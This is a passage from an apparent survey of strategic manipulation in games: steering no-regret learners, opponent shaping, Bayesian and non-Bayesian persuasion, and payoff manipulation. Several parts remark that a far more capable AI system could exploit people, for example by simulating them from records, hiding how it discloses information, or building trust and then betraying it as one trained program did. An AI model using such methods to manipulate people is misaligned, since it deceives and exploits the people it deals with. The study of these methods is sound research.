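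A learner can get this protection by running a copy of an ordinary no-regret algorithm for each of her actions and combining their outputs. She learns more slowly this way, because each copy learns only from its own share of her experience. According to Hartline, the best bound of this type is 2h√(k ln k / T), so she needs k times as many rounds for the same guarantee. With 100 actions, payoffs between 0 and 1, and 10,000 rounds, external regret is bounded by 0.04, but the bound on swap regret is 0.43, which is too weak to be much use.

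A learner's small regrets can also matter a lot to the other player. Suppose the learner gains only 0.01 by choosing Right over Left, but her choice of Left is worth 1 to the optimizer. If she mistakenly plays Left half the time, her regret is only 0.005 a round, while the optimizer gets 0.5 a round more than it would against someone who always responded correctly. An algorithm that has to learn about much larger payoffs at the same time may take a long time to correct such a mistake. People are probably easiest to steer when they barely care about a choice that matters a lot to someone else.

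An optimizer can lead even a perfect no-swap-regret learner to the Stackelberg outcome, which roughly halves Column's payoff in Conitzer and Sandholm's game. No-swap-regret learning also gives players less protection in games where they have private information or move several times within a round. Hartline notes that those games require stricter standards than swap regret.

### What holds the manipulator back

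An optimizer gains much less in a zero-sum game, because every point it wins above the game's value adds to the learner's regret. *Noise Shapes the Surplus* (Su and Vlatakis-Gkaragkounis, 2026) illustrates the remaining gain with a penalty kick. Suppose the goalkeeper uses exponential weights and adds 10 percent to the weight of a side whenever diving there would have saved the shot. If the kicker alternates between left and right, the goalkeeper is equally likely to dive either way before each left kick. Before each right kick, he dives left 52.4 percent of the time because the last kick went left. The kicker therefore scores on 51.2 percent of her kicks instead of 50 percent.

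A goalkeeper can reduce this advantage by making smaller adjustments as the kicks go on. With the usual schedule, the total gain grows only as the square root of the number of kicks, so the average gain per kick shrinks towards zero.

Su and Vlatakis-Gkaragkounis asked whether noise would protect the goalkeeper further, for instance if he relied on inaccurate scouting reports. Under fairly general conditions, noise keeps the kicker's total gain bounded if she repeats a fixed mixture. But if she knows his learning rule and can estimate how he responds to the noise on average, she can often still make gains that grow like the square root of the number of kicks. Their results cover only zero-sum games, so they don't show how noise would affect the larger gains in the two-phase game.

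In other games, the optimizer may be unable to compute the best plan. *The Complexity of Strategizing Against No-Regret Learners* (Su and Vlatakis-Gkaragkounis, 2026) considers an optimizer that knows both players' payoffs and exactly how a mean-based learner will respond. It proves that no efficient algorithm can always find a plan whose payoff per round is within a certain fixed amount of the best plan's, unless P = NP, which most computer scientists doubt.

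Their proof takes a known hard problem, finding a large set of points in a network with no two of them linked, and turns it into a game. The optimizer activates a point by building up the learner's total for one of her actions, and later collects a reward from it. Other actions limit the reward if the optimizer has activated linked points. A near-optimal plan would therefore reveal a large unlinked set.

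This is a weak defence in practice. It concerns the hardest games in a family where the number of actions grows with the length of play, and it rules out only near-optimal plans. The two-phase plan needs almost no computing power and still beats the Stackelberg value.

A more practical obstacle is that the optimizer may not know the learner's payoffs. Brown and colleagues (2023) showed that against some learners, including mean-based ones, such an optimizer may need a number of rounds that grows exponentially with the number of its own actions to find a strategy close to the Stackelberg strategy. *Leveraging Machine-Learned Advice in Strategic Interactions with No-Regret Learners* (Handina, Li and colleagues, 2026) builds on this result and shows that an accurate simulator of the learner can reduce the number of rounds to a polynomial in a large class of games, even counting those played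 against the simulator.

If the optimizer has only a prediction of the learner's payoffs, which may be wrong, they find that it generally can't guarantee itself both nearly the Stackelberg value if the prediction is good and low regret if it is bad. A learner who keeps her payoffs private therefore forces the optimizer either to explore slowly or to risk relying on a wrong prediction. That protection would be weak against an AI system with records of millions of similar people, since it could build a good simulator of her before they interact.

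Several learners can be harder to steer than one. *Playing against no-regret players* (2022) gives an example with two no-regret learners in which the optimizer gets less than its Stackelberg value. The learners also respond to each other, so the optimizer can count on only a lower amount, calculated by assuming that their responses form a correlated equilibrium.

### Misleading one's own agent

People increasingly let software learn on their behalf, which gives them an indirect way to steer one another. *How and Why to Manipulate Your Own Agent* (Kolumbus and Nisan, 2021) studies users who each tell a no-regret agent what they want and then leave the agents to play. A user can sometimes do better by lying to their own agent, even though it works for them, because what it does also affects what the other agents learn.

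Suppose Row and Column delegate Conitzer and Sandholm's game to such agents. If both users tell the truth, Row's agent learns to play Up, Column's agent learns to play Left, and Row gets 2. If Row instead tells its agent that Down against Left yields 5, when it really yields 1, the agents' average behaviour settles at a mixed equilibrium of the false game, in which Row's agent plays Up half the time and Column's agent plays Left a quarter of the time. Row's true average is then 3, and Column's falls from 1 to 0.5. Larger lies bring Row's average closer to 3.5, its Stackelberg value. Kolumbus and Nisan prove that a player with a dominant action, one that is best whatever the other does, can gain by misreporting if its Stackelberg outcome differs from the truthful equilibrium and the agent accepts a wide enough range of reports.

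Lying to one's own agent works as a commitment device here. The agent pursues the false goal as if it were the real one, so the other agent has to adapt to it. Miller and colleagues expect an AGI to commit itself in a similar way by rewriting its own utility function, but lying to an agent is simpler and requires no self-modification.

If all users misreport, the outcome can be better or worse than if all are honest. Kolumbus and Nisan give a game like the one above in which both users are better off when both misreport. They also analyse two firms that compete on output. With their numbers rescaled to match the market in the discussion of commitment, the price is 24 minus total output and each unit costs 12 to make.

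| Costs the firms report | Output of each | Profit of each |
|---|---|---|
| **12 and 12 (true)** | 4 and 4 | 16 and 16 |
| **9 and 12** | 6 and 3 | 18 and 9 |
| **9.6 and 9.6** | 4.8 and 4.8 | 11.52 and 11.52 |

A firm that understates its costs makes its agent overproduce, and the rival's agent learns to cut back. The first firm then earns exactly what a Stackelberg leader would. But the rival has the same incentive to understate, and in the equilibrium between the two firms, both report costs of 9.6 and earn less than if they had been honest. Customers benefit from the lower price.

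Kolumbus and Nisan found a similar reversal in auctions. In a second-price auction, where the winner pays the second-highest bid, a person bidding directly does best to bid her true value, but users who bid through learning agents gain by lying to them about that value. In a first-price auction, where the winner pays her own bid, users prefer to tell their agents the truth. A rule that gives people a reason to be honest when they act directly may not do so when they act through learning software.

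### Opponent shaping

In machine learning, opponent shaping means that one learning program takes into account how its behaviour will change what another program learns. The best-known early method is LOLA, short for Learning with Opponent-Learning Awareness, which Jakob Foerster and colleagues introduced in 2018. An ordinary learner adjusts its strategy in the direction that would raise its payoff if the opponent's strategy stayed the same. LOLA assumes that the opponent is about to make such an adjustment and picks the direction that would be best after the opponent has made it.

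Chicken shows the difference. Suppose each driver currently swerves half the time, as in the mixed equilibrium. If the first driver swerves with probability x, the second gains 1 − 2x by swerving instead of going straight. If the first driver is an ordinary learner, it leaves x unchanged because changing it would not raise its own payoff. A LOLA learner also accounts for how the other driver learns. Lowering x slightly would teach the other driver to swerve more, which helps the first driver, and does not at first lower the first driver's own payoff. The LOLA learner therefore goes straight more and more often until the other driver always swerves, leaving it with a payoff of 4 and the other with 2. If both drivers use LOLA, both go straight more often and crash more often until one of them gives way.

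Shaping had a more cooperative result in the repeated prisoner's dilemma. Two ordinary learning programs usually end up defecting, whereas Foerster and colleagues found that two LOLA programs learned tit for tat. Each program took into account how its behavior would affect what the other learned, and cooperating only when the other did made cooperation more rewarding for the other. But LOLA needs a lot of computation to work out how both players' adjustments interact, and the original version needs to know the opponent's internal settings.

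M-FOS, a method that Chris Lu and colleagues published in 2022, avoids those calculations. It treats the opponent's whole course of learning as one long game and learns to play that game by trial and error. Against ordinary learners in the repeated prisoner's dilemma, it learned the kind of extortion that zero-determinant strategies enforce.

Advantage Alignment, which Juan Duque and colleagues presented in 2025, reduces shaping to a simpler rule. The program becomes more likely to repeat actions that are good for the other player when the interaction so far has gone well for the program, and less likely to repeat them when it has gone badly. The program no longer needs the opponent's internal settings, but it must see the opponent's rewards and estimate what each action is worth to the opponent. Duque and colleagues also tested the method in a simulated orchard that dies if players pick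 too many apples. Five copies of their program shared the orchard with two programs that exploited it, and kept more trees alive for longer than ordinary learners did.

Liu and colleagues get learners to cooperate by redefining regret. Their version compares a player's results with what another strategy would have earned if the opponents had reacted to it. Two tit-for-tat players have almost no regret on this measure, because defecting would have provoked retaliation. In experiments with Stag Hunt, a game in which both players do best by cooperating but acting alone is safer, learners who minimised the new regret reached more cooperative outcomes with higher payoffs.

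This type of regret is harder to minimise. If opponents may react to the past in any way, no learner can make it vanish in the worst case. For instance, a learner that defects once against an opponent that never forgives cannot recover. Liu and colleagues therefore limit how strongly players' behaviour depends on the distant past. Their method suits a learner whose opponents forget old moves, but a far more capable opponent may not forget them.

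Shaping seems to produce cooperation when both sides can do it and the game rewards cooperation. If an extortionate program plays another shaper, the other shaper learns to resist, and both lose. An ordinary learner doesn't resist in this way, so what happens to it depends on the aims of the program shaping it.

An experiment with people had a similar result. Amir Dezfouli, Richard Nock and Peter Dayan (2020) first trained a neural network to imitate how people learn in simple decision tasks. They then trained a second program to steer the imitation, and found that it could also steer real people. In a task based on trust, a program rewarded for its own earnings learned to build up trust and then betray it. A program rewarded for equal earnings guided people towards fair outcomes. The participants could learn from the programs but had no comparable model of how the programs chose, and their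 outcomes depended on what the experimenters had rewarded the programs for.

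## Controlling what the other player knows and believes

Steering a learner takes many rounds, and the steerer often has to give something up in the early ones. A message, by contrast, can change what someone does even in a game played only once. The sender may commit in advance to a rule for what he will reveal, make claims with nothing to back them up, or lie to someone who takes his words at face value.

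### The prosecutor and the judge

*Bayesian Persuasion* (Kamenica and Gentzkow, 2011) analyses a sender who commits to a rule. The receiver knows how the messages came about and updates her beliefs by Bayes' rule. In the main example, a prosecutor wants a conviction whatever the truth, while a judge wants the right verdict. Both know that 30 percent of defendants are guilty. The judge convicts if she thinks guilt is at least 50 percent likely. The prosecutor decides how to investigate, such as which witnesses to call and which forensic tests to order, but by law he must report the full result.

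Without an investigation, the judge acquits everyone. If the investigation always uncovers the truth, she convicts 30 percent. The prosecutor does best with an investigation that always points to guilt when the defendant is guilty, and does so three times in seven when the defendant is innocent. For 100 defendants, it gives these results:

| | Points to guilt | Points to innocence |
|---|---|---|
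| **30 guilty defendants** | 30 | 0 |
| **70 innocent defendants** | 30 | 40 |

Half of the 60 defendants in the first column are guilty, which is just enough for the judge to convict them all. She convicts 60 percent of defendants even though she knows both that 70 percent are innocent and why the prosecutor chose this investigation.

He can't do better, because of a constraint on her beliefs. Suppose report s arrives with probability P(s) and leads her to believe in guilt with probability P(guilty | s). By Bayes' rule, the product of the two is the probability that the defendant is guilty and report s arrives. Adding up over all possible reports gives

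Σ P(s) × P(guilty | s) = P(guilty) = 0.3.

Her beliefs after the reports must therefore average out to her belief beforehand, which is 0.3. If she convicts with probability c, and believes in guilt with probability at least 0.5 whenever she convicts, then 0.5c can't exceed 0.3, so c is at most 0.6.

Kamenica and Gentzkow prove that Bayes' rule constrains only the average of the receiver's possible beliefs, which must equal his prior belief. Some investigation can produce any set of beliefs that meets this condition. They also show that the sender's gain under commitment is the most he could gain from a Bayesian receiver through any form of communication. The prosecutor therefore can't get a Bayesian judge to convict more than 60 percent of the time, however eloquent he is.

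Commitment of this kind is fairly common. Medical journals require researchers to register clinical trials before enrolling patients, and software makers let customers try a limited version of a program. A car salesman can do the same by admitting to some customers that a car isn't right for them, which makes the others more willing to buy.

### Why a lone Bayesian can't lose by listening

The constraint on average beliefs also protects the judge. Write U(a, μ) for her expected payoff from action a when she believes in guilt with probability μ. This payoff is a weighted average of what the action pays if the defendant is guilty and what it pays if he is innocent, with her belief as the weight. If her beliefs after the reports average out to her initial belief μ₀, her payoffs from always taking the same action average out to U(a, μ₀). But she can choose a different action after each report,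 so

Σ P(s) × max over a of U(a, μₛ) ≥ max over a of U(a, μ₀).

The left side is what she expects if she listens, and the right side is what she expects if she hears nothing. The inequality holds no matter how clever the sender is.

The inequality doesn't guarantee the judge a gain. Without a report, she is right about 70 defendants in 100. With the prosecutor's investigation, she correctly acquits 40 and correctly convicts 30, which is still 70, so the prosecutor gets the whole benefit of the evidence. The inequality also doesn't protect the defendants, and 30 innocent people go to prison who would otherwise have gone free.

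The judge must also know the real rule. If the prosecutor secretly arranges for every investigation to point to guilt, the judge may still believe that only three in seven innocent defendants get that result. She then convicts everyone and is right 30 times in 100. A far more capable sender may find it easier to hide the rule than to improve on it.

The other player's preferences and decision rule must also stay fixed. Gans points out in *Bayesian Non-Persuasion* that a judge instructing a jury can affect the verdict by how she states the law, without changing any juror's view of the facts. This influence can be strongest when the jurors are already close to the threshold for conviction.

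Gathering her own evidence would help the judge if the prosecutor's report stayed the same. When the report points to guilt, she is exactly indifferent between convicting and acquitting, so even a little more evidence would raise her payoff. But a sender who expects the receiver to gather evidence may change what he reveals. *A Theorem on Bayesian Updating* identifies settings in which better outside information, or additional senders, leads senders to reveal less and leaves the receiver worse off.

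### Talk without commitment

Now suppose the prosecutor already knows whether each defendant is guilty and has made no commitment. *Strategic Communication with Lying Costs* distinguishes two standard cases. Under verifiable disclosure, the prosecutor can withhold information but can't lie. In cheap talk, he can say anything without penalty.

| What the prosecutor can do | Defendants convicted | Correct verdicts |
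|---|---|---|
| **Commit to an investigation in advance** | 60% | 70% |
| **Withhold proof but not fake it** | 30% | 100% |
| **Say anything** | 0% | 70% |

If the prosecutor can prove guilt whenever it exists, the judge treats his silence as a sign of innocence. If he can only assert guilt, he will do so in every case, so she ignores him.

Cheap talk can still convey something when the two sides' interests partly coincide. Suppose an adviser knows what percentage of her savings a client should put into shares, while the client knows only that every figure from 0 to 100 is equally likely. The adviser earns commission and wants her to invest 10 points more than is best for her. For each of them, the loss from missing their preferred figure is proportional to the square of the miss. If she believed his exact figures, he would add 10 points to each, and if she subtracted 10 to correct for this,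 he would add 20.

Crawford and Sobel (1982), in *Strategic Information Transmission*, showed that in equilibrium such a sender in effect reports only which of several ranges the truth lies in. Here the adviser can credibly say only "below 30" or "above 30", and the client invests 15 percent or 65 percent. When the right figure is exactly 30, he would like 40, which is equally far from 15 and 65. He prefers 15 to 65 when the right figure is below 30, and 65 to 15 when it is above, so he has no reason to lie about the range. Kono and Kandori (2021), in *Corrigendum to Crawford and Sobel (1982)*, repaired an error in the proof that such equilibria exist.

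These two crude messages reduce the client's average squared error by 63 percent compared with no advice. If the adviser's bias were only 2 points, he could distinguish five ranges. With a bias of 25 points or more, he could convey nothing. The vagueness hurts him too, because before he learns the right figure he would also prefer the equilibrium with the most ranges. Being cleverer doesn't let him convey more if the client knows the size of his bias, but he could gain by hiding it.

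### Lying to the credulous

In both kinds of equilibrium, nobody is systematically fooled. Crawford (2001), in *Lying for Strategic Advantage*, notes that lying is therefore hard to explain with standard methods, which assume that players correctly anticipate one another's strategies. He allows for players who don't, and uses D-Day in 1944 as his example. *Outguessing and Deception in Novel Strategic Situations* gives deliberately exaggerated payoffs for D-Day. The table shows what the Allies get, and the Germans lose the same amount.

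| | Germans defend Calais | Germans defend Normandy |
|---|---|---|
| **Allies attack Calais** | −1 | 2 |
| **Allies attack Normandy** | 1 | −1 |

Calais is closer to England, so it is worth more to the Allies if undefended. In equilibrium the Allies attack Calais 40 percent of the time, the Germans defend it 60 percent of the time, and the Allies' average payoff is 0.2. Because the game is zero-sum, announcing where the Allies will land changes nothing if everyone is sophisticated.

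Suppose instead that the German commander may be credulous, in which case he defends whatever place the Allies name. Both sides know the odds of this, but the Allies don't know which type of commander they face. They announce Normandy. If the chance of a credulous commander is at most 40 percent, a sophisticated one can defend Calais often enough that it is still defended 60 percent of the time overall. The Allies still average 0.2, and a credulous commander does no worse than a sophisticated one. If the chance is 50 percent, Calais is undefended at least half the time, whatever a sophisticated commander does, so the Allies attack it and average 0.5.

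Crawford's model in *Lying for Strategic Advantage* allows for unsophisticated players on both sides. In many cases rational players exploit them without being fooled themselves, and in others the rational players' strategies protect everyone. The simpler version here can't explain why the Allies feinted at Calais and landed in Normandy, because under its assumptions feinting at Normandy and landing at Calais would work at least as well.

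The presence of sophisticated people also fails to protect credulous ones if the liar can tell the two apart. The Allies could then lie only to commanders who would believe them and get a payoff of 2 each time.

### Receivers who depart from Bayes' rule

A receiver may know exactly how a sender generates his messages and still draw the wrong conclusions from them. *Non-Bayesian Persuasion* (de Clippel and Zhang, 2020) extends the prosecutor's problem to a large class of such mistakes, in which the receiver's belief is a fixed distortion of the one Bayes' rule would give. The class ranges from a stubborn receiver, who never changes her mind and is the worst kind for a sender, to a gullible one, who adopts any belief the sender suggests.

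Several kinds of judge can be compared, assuming that the prosecutor knows how each one reasons and picks the best investigation for her:

| Judge | Defendants convicted | Correct verdicts |
|---|---|---|
| **Never changes her mind** | 0% | 70% |
| **Moves only halfway to the correct belief** | 43% | 87% |
| **Follows Bayes' rule** | 60% | 70% |
| **Ignores how rare guilt is** | 100% | 30% |

The judge who moves halfway assigns guilt a probability of 0.5 only when the correct probability is 0.7. The prosecutor therefore has to give her better evidence, and she is right more often than the Bayesian judge. De Clippel and Zhang find something similar in a market, where a buyer biased against a product can do better than an unbiased one because the seller has to be more selective about when to recommend it.

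The judge ignores how rare guilt is and convicts whenever a report is at least as likely for a guilty defendant as for an innocent one. If an investigation points to guilt every time, she therefore convicts everyone. She would be right far more often if she heard nothing, so the guarantee for Bayesian receivers doesn't extend to her.

The receiver's mistakes in updating beliefs don't always favour the sender. De Clippel and Zhang prove that, for any two updating rules in a broad class that includes Bayes' rule, neither serves the sender at least as well as the other under every possible combination of payoffs.

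Correlation neglect, a mistake outside the class, is more dangerous. The receiver treats several messages as independent when they share a source. Suppose a forensic test comes back positive for every guilty defendant and for six in seven innocent ones. One positive result raises the judge's belief in guilt only from 30 to 33 percent. If six witnesses each report that same result and she counts it six times, her belief rises to 52 percent and she convicts. The prosecutor then wins convictions against 90 percent of defendants, and only 40 percent of the verdicts are right. With enough messages, a sender can come close to the outcome he most prefers.

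A sender can also gain by revealing information in stages, though not if the receiver is Bayesian. In *Sequential Non-Bayesian Persuasion*, Azrieli and Das (2025) show that the sender often gains when the receiver, like the halfway judge, moves only part of the way towards the correct belief each time. *Dynamic Non-Bayesian Persuasion* (2025) also studies gradual disclosure.

A sender can exploit these mistakes only if she knows about them. The investigation that wins convictions in 60 percent of cases leaves the judge exactly 50 percent sure of guilt, so it wins none if the judge secretly requires 51 percent. In Robertson's version, the judge is loss-averse, and persuasion becomes impossible if the prosecutor underestimates how loss-averse the judge is. A sender who fears misjudging the threshold by up to 5 percentage points should aim for a belief of 55 percent, which reduces convictions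 to 54.5 percent. Kosterina (2022), in *Persuasion with unknown beliefs*, likewise finds that a sender who doesn't know the receiver's initial belief has to hedge. Keeping one's standards private therefore gives some protection, though less against a sender who can infer them from past decisions.

### Supplying an interpretation

A persuader doesn't need new facts if he can change how people interpret the facts they already have. *Using Models to Persuade* (Schwartzstein and Sunderam, 2019) describes an investor who is considering an entrepreneur's sixth startup. The first two failed and the next three succeeded. The investor initially thinks every success rate from 0 to 100 percent is equally likely, and that the same rate applies to all the startups. Bayes' rule then gives the sixth a (3 + 1)/(5 + 2) = 57 percent chance of success.

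The persuader suggests that the entrepreneur changed after the second failure, so only the last three startups count. The estimate rises to (3 + 1)/(3 + 2) = 80 percent. The investor chooses whichever story makes the record more likely. With a single success rate, the probability of this exact sequence is 1/60, or 1.7 percent. With a fresh start after two failures, it is 1/3 × 1/4 = 1/12, or 8.3 percent, so she adopts the persuader's story even if it is false.

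She overlooks that the persuader picked his story after seeing the record. Suppose she had thought beforehand that there was a 10 percent chance of a change, equally likely in any of the four gaps between startups. His story would have started with a probability of 2.5 percent, and the record would have raised it only to about 11 percent. Averaging over all the possibilities, she would have put the sixth startup's chance of success at about 61 percent.

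Schwartzstein and Sunderam assume that people can judge stories but can't come up with their own, and that they don't discount a story because the teller is biased. Listening may leave such people worse off on average. Private messages tailored to each person give the persuader more power, because a story that convinces one person may not convince another.

Even these receivers have some protection. If a story raises the probability of a claim from μ₀ to μ, Bayes' rule implies that the known facts have a probability of at most μ₀/μ under that story. A story that changes beliefs a lot must therefore make the facts unlikely, and receivers will prefer any story that makes them likely. Schwartzstein and Sunderam use the example of a basketball player who makes a single free throw. To raise the probability that he is the next LeBron James from one in a million to one half, a story would have to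 give a successful free throw a probability of at most two in a million, which nobody who has watched basketball would accept.

The protection is weakest when outcomes depend heavily on chance, as in financial markets, because a false story can then easily fit the past better than the true one. A watchdog who tells the truth may lose for the same reason. More data can make the problem worse by giving the persuader more patterns to choose from. Competition between persuaders favours stories that fit the past too well, and these leave people close to what they believed at the start. That limits how far anyone can mislead them but also stops them from learning.

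Eliaz, Spiegler and Thysen, in *Strategic Interpretations*, consider a sender who also influences how the receiver understands his messages. De Clippel and Zhang note that such a sender can sometimes persuade the receiver completely. Galperti (2015) analyses a persuader who reveals something to which the receiver had given zero probability, in which case Bayes' rule does not determine what the receiver should then believe.

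### When to refuse to listen

In a zero-sum game, a player loses nothing by ignoring her opponent's messages, and the client can safely ignore an adviser whose bias exceeds 25 points. A single Bayesian receiver whose interests partly match the sender's can usually learn something from the sender's messages. She may still gain by ignoring weak evidence if she commits to doing so before the sender decides what to reveal.

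Suppose the judge commits to acquitting unless guilt is at least 90 percent likely. The prosecutor's best investigation then gets one-third of defendants convicted (0.3/0.9), and 96.7 percent of the judge's verdicts are right, up from 70 percent. If she demands certainty, he does best by revealing everything. Kamenica and Gentzkow note that the receiver can force full disclosure this way when both sides can commit and one action is worst for the sender whatever the truth, because she can threaten to take that action if any doubt remains. But carrying out the threat might require the judge to acquit a defendant who is 80 percent likely to be guilty. The threat also backfires if no investigation can provide certainty, because she then acquits everyone.

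A player may also want to stay ignorant because of how others would react to the information. Suppose a flood is equally likely to destroy either of two farmers' crops, and the surviving crop will be worth 100. If they agree beforehand to share it, each is sure of 50. If a truthful forecaster first announces whose field will flood, the farmer whose crop is safe won't agree to share, so one ends up with 100 and the other with nothing. If both farmers dislike risk, they would prefer that neither heard the forecast. The guarantee for a lone Bayesian doesn't apply here, because each farmer's payoff depends on what the other does with the news. One of Schelling's defences, being out of reach when a threat arrives, works for a similar reason.

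Someone who misinterprets evidence may do better to ignore a sender who understands her mistakes. The judge who ignores how rare guilt is should stop listening, because she would then be right 70 percent of the time instead of 30, but the judge who revises her belief only half as much as the evidence warrants should keep listening. To choose correctly, each judge would have to know her own bias, which the sender may know better than she does.

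A person can also accept facts from an interested party without accepting that party's interpretation of them. The person can guard against a slanted interpretation by choosing one before the facts arrive, as experimental economists do when they register their hypotheses in advance. Ispano (2022), in *The perils of a coherent narrative*, studies a decision-maker who hears the persuader's interpretation before the news and accepts it only if it is consistent with how often each kind of news occurs. This test can sometimes leave both sides worse off than if the persuader could offer a separate interpretation for each piece of news, even when the interpretations don't fit together.

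## Changing the other player's payoffs

A player can protect herself from persuasion by not listening, but she can't ignore a change in her payoffs. If someone promises her money for taking a particular action, her best response may change, and so may the best responses of everyone who expects her to react, even though the rules and the available actions stay the same.

In *K-Implementation*, Monderer and Tennenholtz (2011) analysed an outside party that can influence players only by promising them payments that depend on what they all do. The players believe these promises, but the party can't forbid actions or fine anyone. Monderer and Tennenholtz worked out how much the party must spend to bring about a given outcome, assuming only that players avoid dominated strategies. A strategy is dominated if some other strategy never does worse and sometimes does better.

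### Promises that never fall due

In the first example, two people each choose an internet line. A person who has a line to herself gets a value of 6 from the fast one or 4 from the slow one. Sharing a line halves its value to each person.

| | Second chooses fast | Second chooses slow |
|---|---|---|
| **First chooses fast** | 3, 3 | 6, 4 |
| **First chooses slow** | 4, 6 | 2, 2 |

There are two pure equilibria, and the players may fail to coordinate on either. Suppose the outside party promises the first player 10 if both choose fast, and the second player 10 if both choose slow. Fast is now better for the first player whatever the second does (13 against 4, or 6 against 2). Slow is better for the second player whatever the first does (4 against 3, or 12 against 6). The first player therefore chooses the fast line and the second chooses the slow line, so the outside party pays nothing.

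Monderer and Tennenholtz proved a general formula for the lowest price of an outcome z:

k(z) = Σ over players i of max over x of [Uᵢ(x, z₋ᵢ) − Uᵢ(z)].

Here Uᵢ(z) is player i's payoff at the outcome z, and Uᵢ(x, z₋ᵢ) is her payoff if she alone switches to action x. The price is therefore the sum of what each player could gain by deviating alone. Nobody can gain this way in an equilibrium, so an outside party can select any pure equilibrium for free. Mutual cooperation in the prisoner's dilemma costs 4, because each of the two suspects could gain 2 by defecting.

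A player inside the game can use the same method, often more cheaply, because it doesn't have to pay itself to play along, as *Games with Payments between Learning Agents* (2024) points out. In Chicken, one driver could promise to pay the other 2 if both swerve. If he swerves, she then gets 5 by swerving and 4 by going straight. If he goes straight, she gets 2 by swerving and 1 by going straight. She therefore swerves, so he goes straight, gets 4 and owes nothing. The result is the same as if he had thrown out his steering wheel, but he can still turn if she misunderstands the offer. If both drivers make this promise, the payments cancel and the game is unchanged.

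### Bad outcomes at no cost

The formula also applies to harmful equilibria. In *Manipulation in Games*, Eidenbenz, Oswald and colleagues add a third option to the prisoner's dilemma. A suspect can confess to the whole robbery, which convicts both suspects. The table shows how many years of a four-year sentence a suspect avoids.

| | Other stays silent | Other testifies | Other confesses |
|---|---|---|---|
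| **Stay silent** | 3 | 0 | 0 |
| **Testify** | 4 | 1 | 0 |
| **Confess** | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Both suspects would normally testify and serve three years each. The police chief now makes an offer to anyone who confesses. If the other suspect testifies, the chief will take two years off the confessor's sentence. If the other suspect stays silent, the confessor will go free with a reward worth another year. The bottom row becomes 5, 2, 0, so confessing is never worse than the alternatives and sometimes better. Both suspects confess, so neither condition is met and each serves the full four years. The chief adds two years in total without giving anything up. A gang leader who wanted both suspects to stay silent would have to pay them, because silence isn't an equilibrium. Paying each suspect the equivalent of one year would save them four years between them.

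Promises of this kind can't reduce anyone's security value, because they only add to a player's payoffs. But this may give players little protection. In the robbery game, a suspect's security value is zero years avoided, since the other suspect can always confess.

Fines are cheaper than rewards, and they remove this protection. A fine of 3 for defecting makes cooperation the better choice in the prisoner's dilemma whatever the other suspect does. Both cooperate, so nobody pays the fine, whereas rewards would have cost 4. *Game Redesign in No-regret Game Playing* (2021) considers a designer who can raise or lower payoffs before each round of a repeated game, at a cost that depends on the changes. The designer can get no-regret learners to play a chosen outcome in all but a small share of rounds, and both that share and the designer's average cost per round shrink to zero as the game gets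 longer. This works whether the designer wants everyone to volunteer for a shared task or wants to harm the players.

### Paying to avoid a subsidy

A promise of money can even serve as a threat. Ramírez, Kolumbus and colleagues (2023), in *Game Manipulators*, start from this game, with Row's payoff first:

| | Column plays Left | Column plays Right |
|---|---|---|
| **Row plays Top** | 4, 14 | 9, 13 |
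| **Row plays Bottom** | 5, 6 | 10, 10 |

Bottom is always better for Row by 1. Column's best response to Bottom is Right, so the only equilibrium gives each of them 10.

Before they play, Column makes Row a binding offer: pay me 3, or I will pay you 2 whenever you play Top. If he pays, his incentives don't change. They play Bottom and Right, and the fee turns 10, 10 into 7, 13. If he refuses, the game becomes:

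| | Column plays Left | Column plays Right |
|---|---|---|
| **Row plays Top** | 6, 12 | 11, 11 |
| **Row plays Bottom** | 5, 6 | 10, 10 |

Top is now always better for Row. Column knows this and plays Left, so Row gets 6 and Column 12. Row therefore prefers to pay the 3. The subsidy hurts him because it changes what Column expects him to do. He gains 2 from it, but her switch from Right to Left lowers his payoff from Top by 5.

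Write a for Row's payoffs and b for Column's. The first subscript is 1 for Top and 2 for Bottom, and the second is 1 for Left and 2 for Right. Let c₁ be the fee and c₂ the subsidy. Ramírez and colleagues give four conditions for a game whose equilibrium is Bottom and Right:

| Condition | In the example | Why it matters |
|---|---|---|
| **a₁₂ + c₂ > a₂₂ > a₁₂** | 11 > 10 > 9 | If Column plays Right, Row prefers Top only with the subsidy |
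| **a₁₁ + c₂ ≥ a₂₁** | 6 ≥ 5 | If Column plays Left, the subsidy makes Top at least as good as Bottom |
| **b₁₁ > b₁₂** | 14 > 13 | Column answers Top with Left |
| **a₂₂ − c₁ > a₁₁ + c₂** | 7 > 6 | Row would rather pay than refuse |

The last condition means the fee and the subsidy together must be less than 6. A subsidy of just over 1 is enough to make Row play Top, so Column could have demanded a fee of almost 5. Row would then keep only slightly more than 5, his security value in the original game.

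Column doesn't mind if Row refuses, because 12 is still more than the 10 she would have without the offer. She would just prefer not to pay the 2 once he has played Top. Ramírez and colleagues suggest that she could deposit the money with a notary or use a smart contract, a blockchain program that pays automatically when its conditions are met.

### Outsiders and counter-offers

Someone who isn't playing can make the same offer. Row faces the same choice, so he should pay the outsider 3 and keep 7, while Column still gets 10. The outsider is in a weaker position than Column was, because it would lose 2 and gain nothing if Row refused. It would then want to withdraw the offer, so the threat works only if the outsider can't withdraw it.

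Ramírez and colleagues compare the outsider to a government that tells a maker of harmful goods to pay a tax or receive a subsidy for producing less. A dominant firm could extort money from a smaller one in the same way.

Row has a good reply. He can refuse the outsider's demand and promise Column 2 for playing Right. She then gets 15 from Right and 14 from Left when he plays Top, so she plays Right. Row gets 9 from the game and 2 from the outsider, and passes 2 on to Column, which leaves him with 9. That is better than the 7 he would keep by paying. The outsider loses 2, so if it expects this reply, it should never make the offer. Any payment to Column between 1 and 4 would work. (The condition that Ramírez and colleagues print is stricter, and would allow only payments below 3.)

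The same reply is less effective against Column's own offer. It would leave Row with 9 and Column with 13, the same amount Column would get from Row's fee. Row saves 2, but Column still gains 3 by making the offer.

A second outsider can extort money from the first. It demands 2 and threatens to pay 2 to Column for playing Right if Row refuses the first outsider's offer. Row would then get 11 by refusing, and the first outsider would lose 2. The first outsider does better by handing over 2 of the 3 it collects from Row and keeping 1.

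Bono and Wolpert, who introduced the general scheme in 2014 under the name "game mining", also considered contracts with both players. Ramírez and colleagues describe a case in which each player does best to accept a contract, whatever the other does, but both are worse off if both accept. The manipulator can promise large sums for outcomes it knows the players won't reach.

### Learners who don't pay

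These predictions assume that Row works out how Column will react to a refusal. Ramírez and colleagues also simulated players who learn by trial and error through a close relative of the exponential weights algorithm. Row's learner chose among four plans, such as "refuse, then play Top". Column's learner chose among plans that each specified a reply if Row paid and a reply if he refused.

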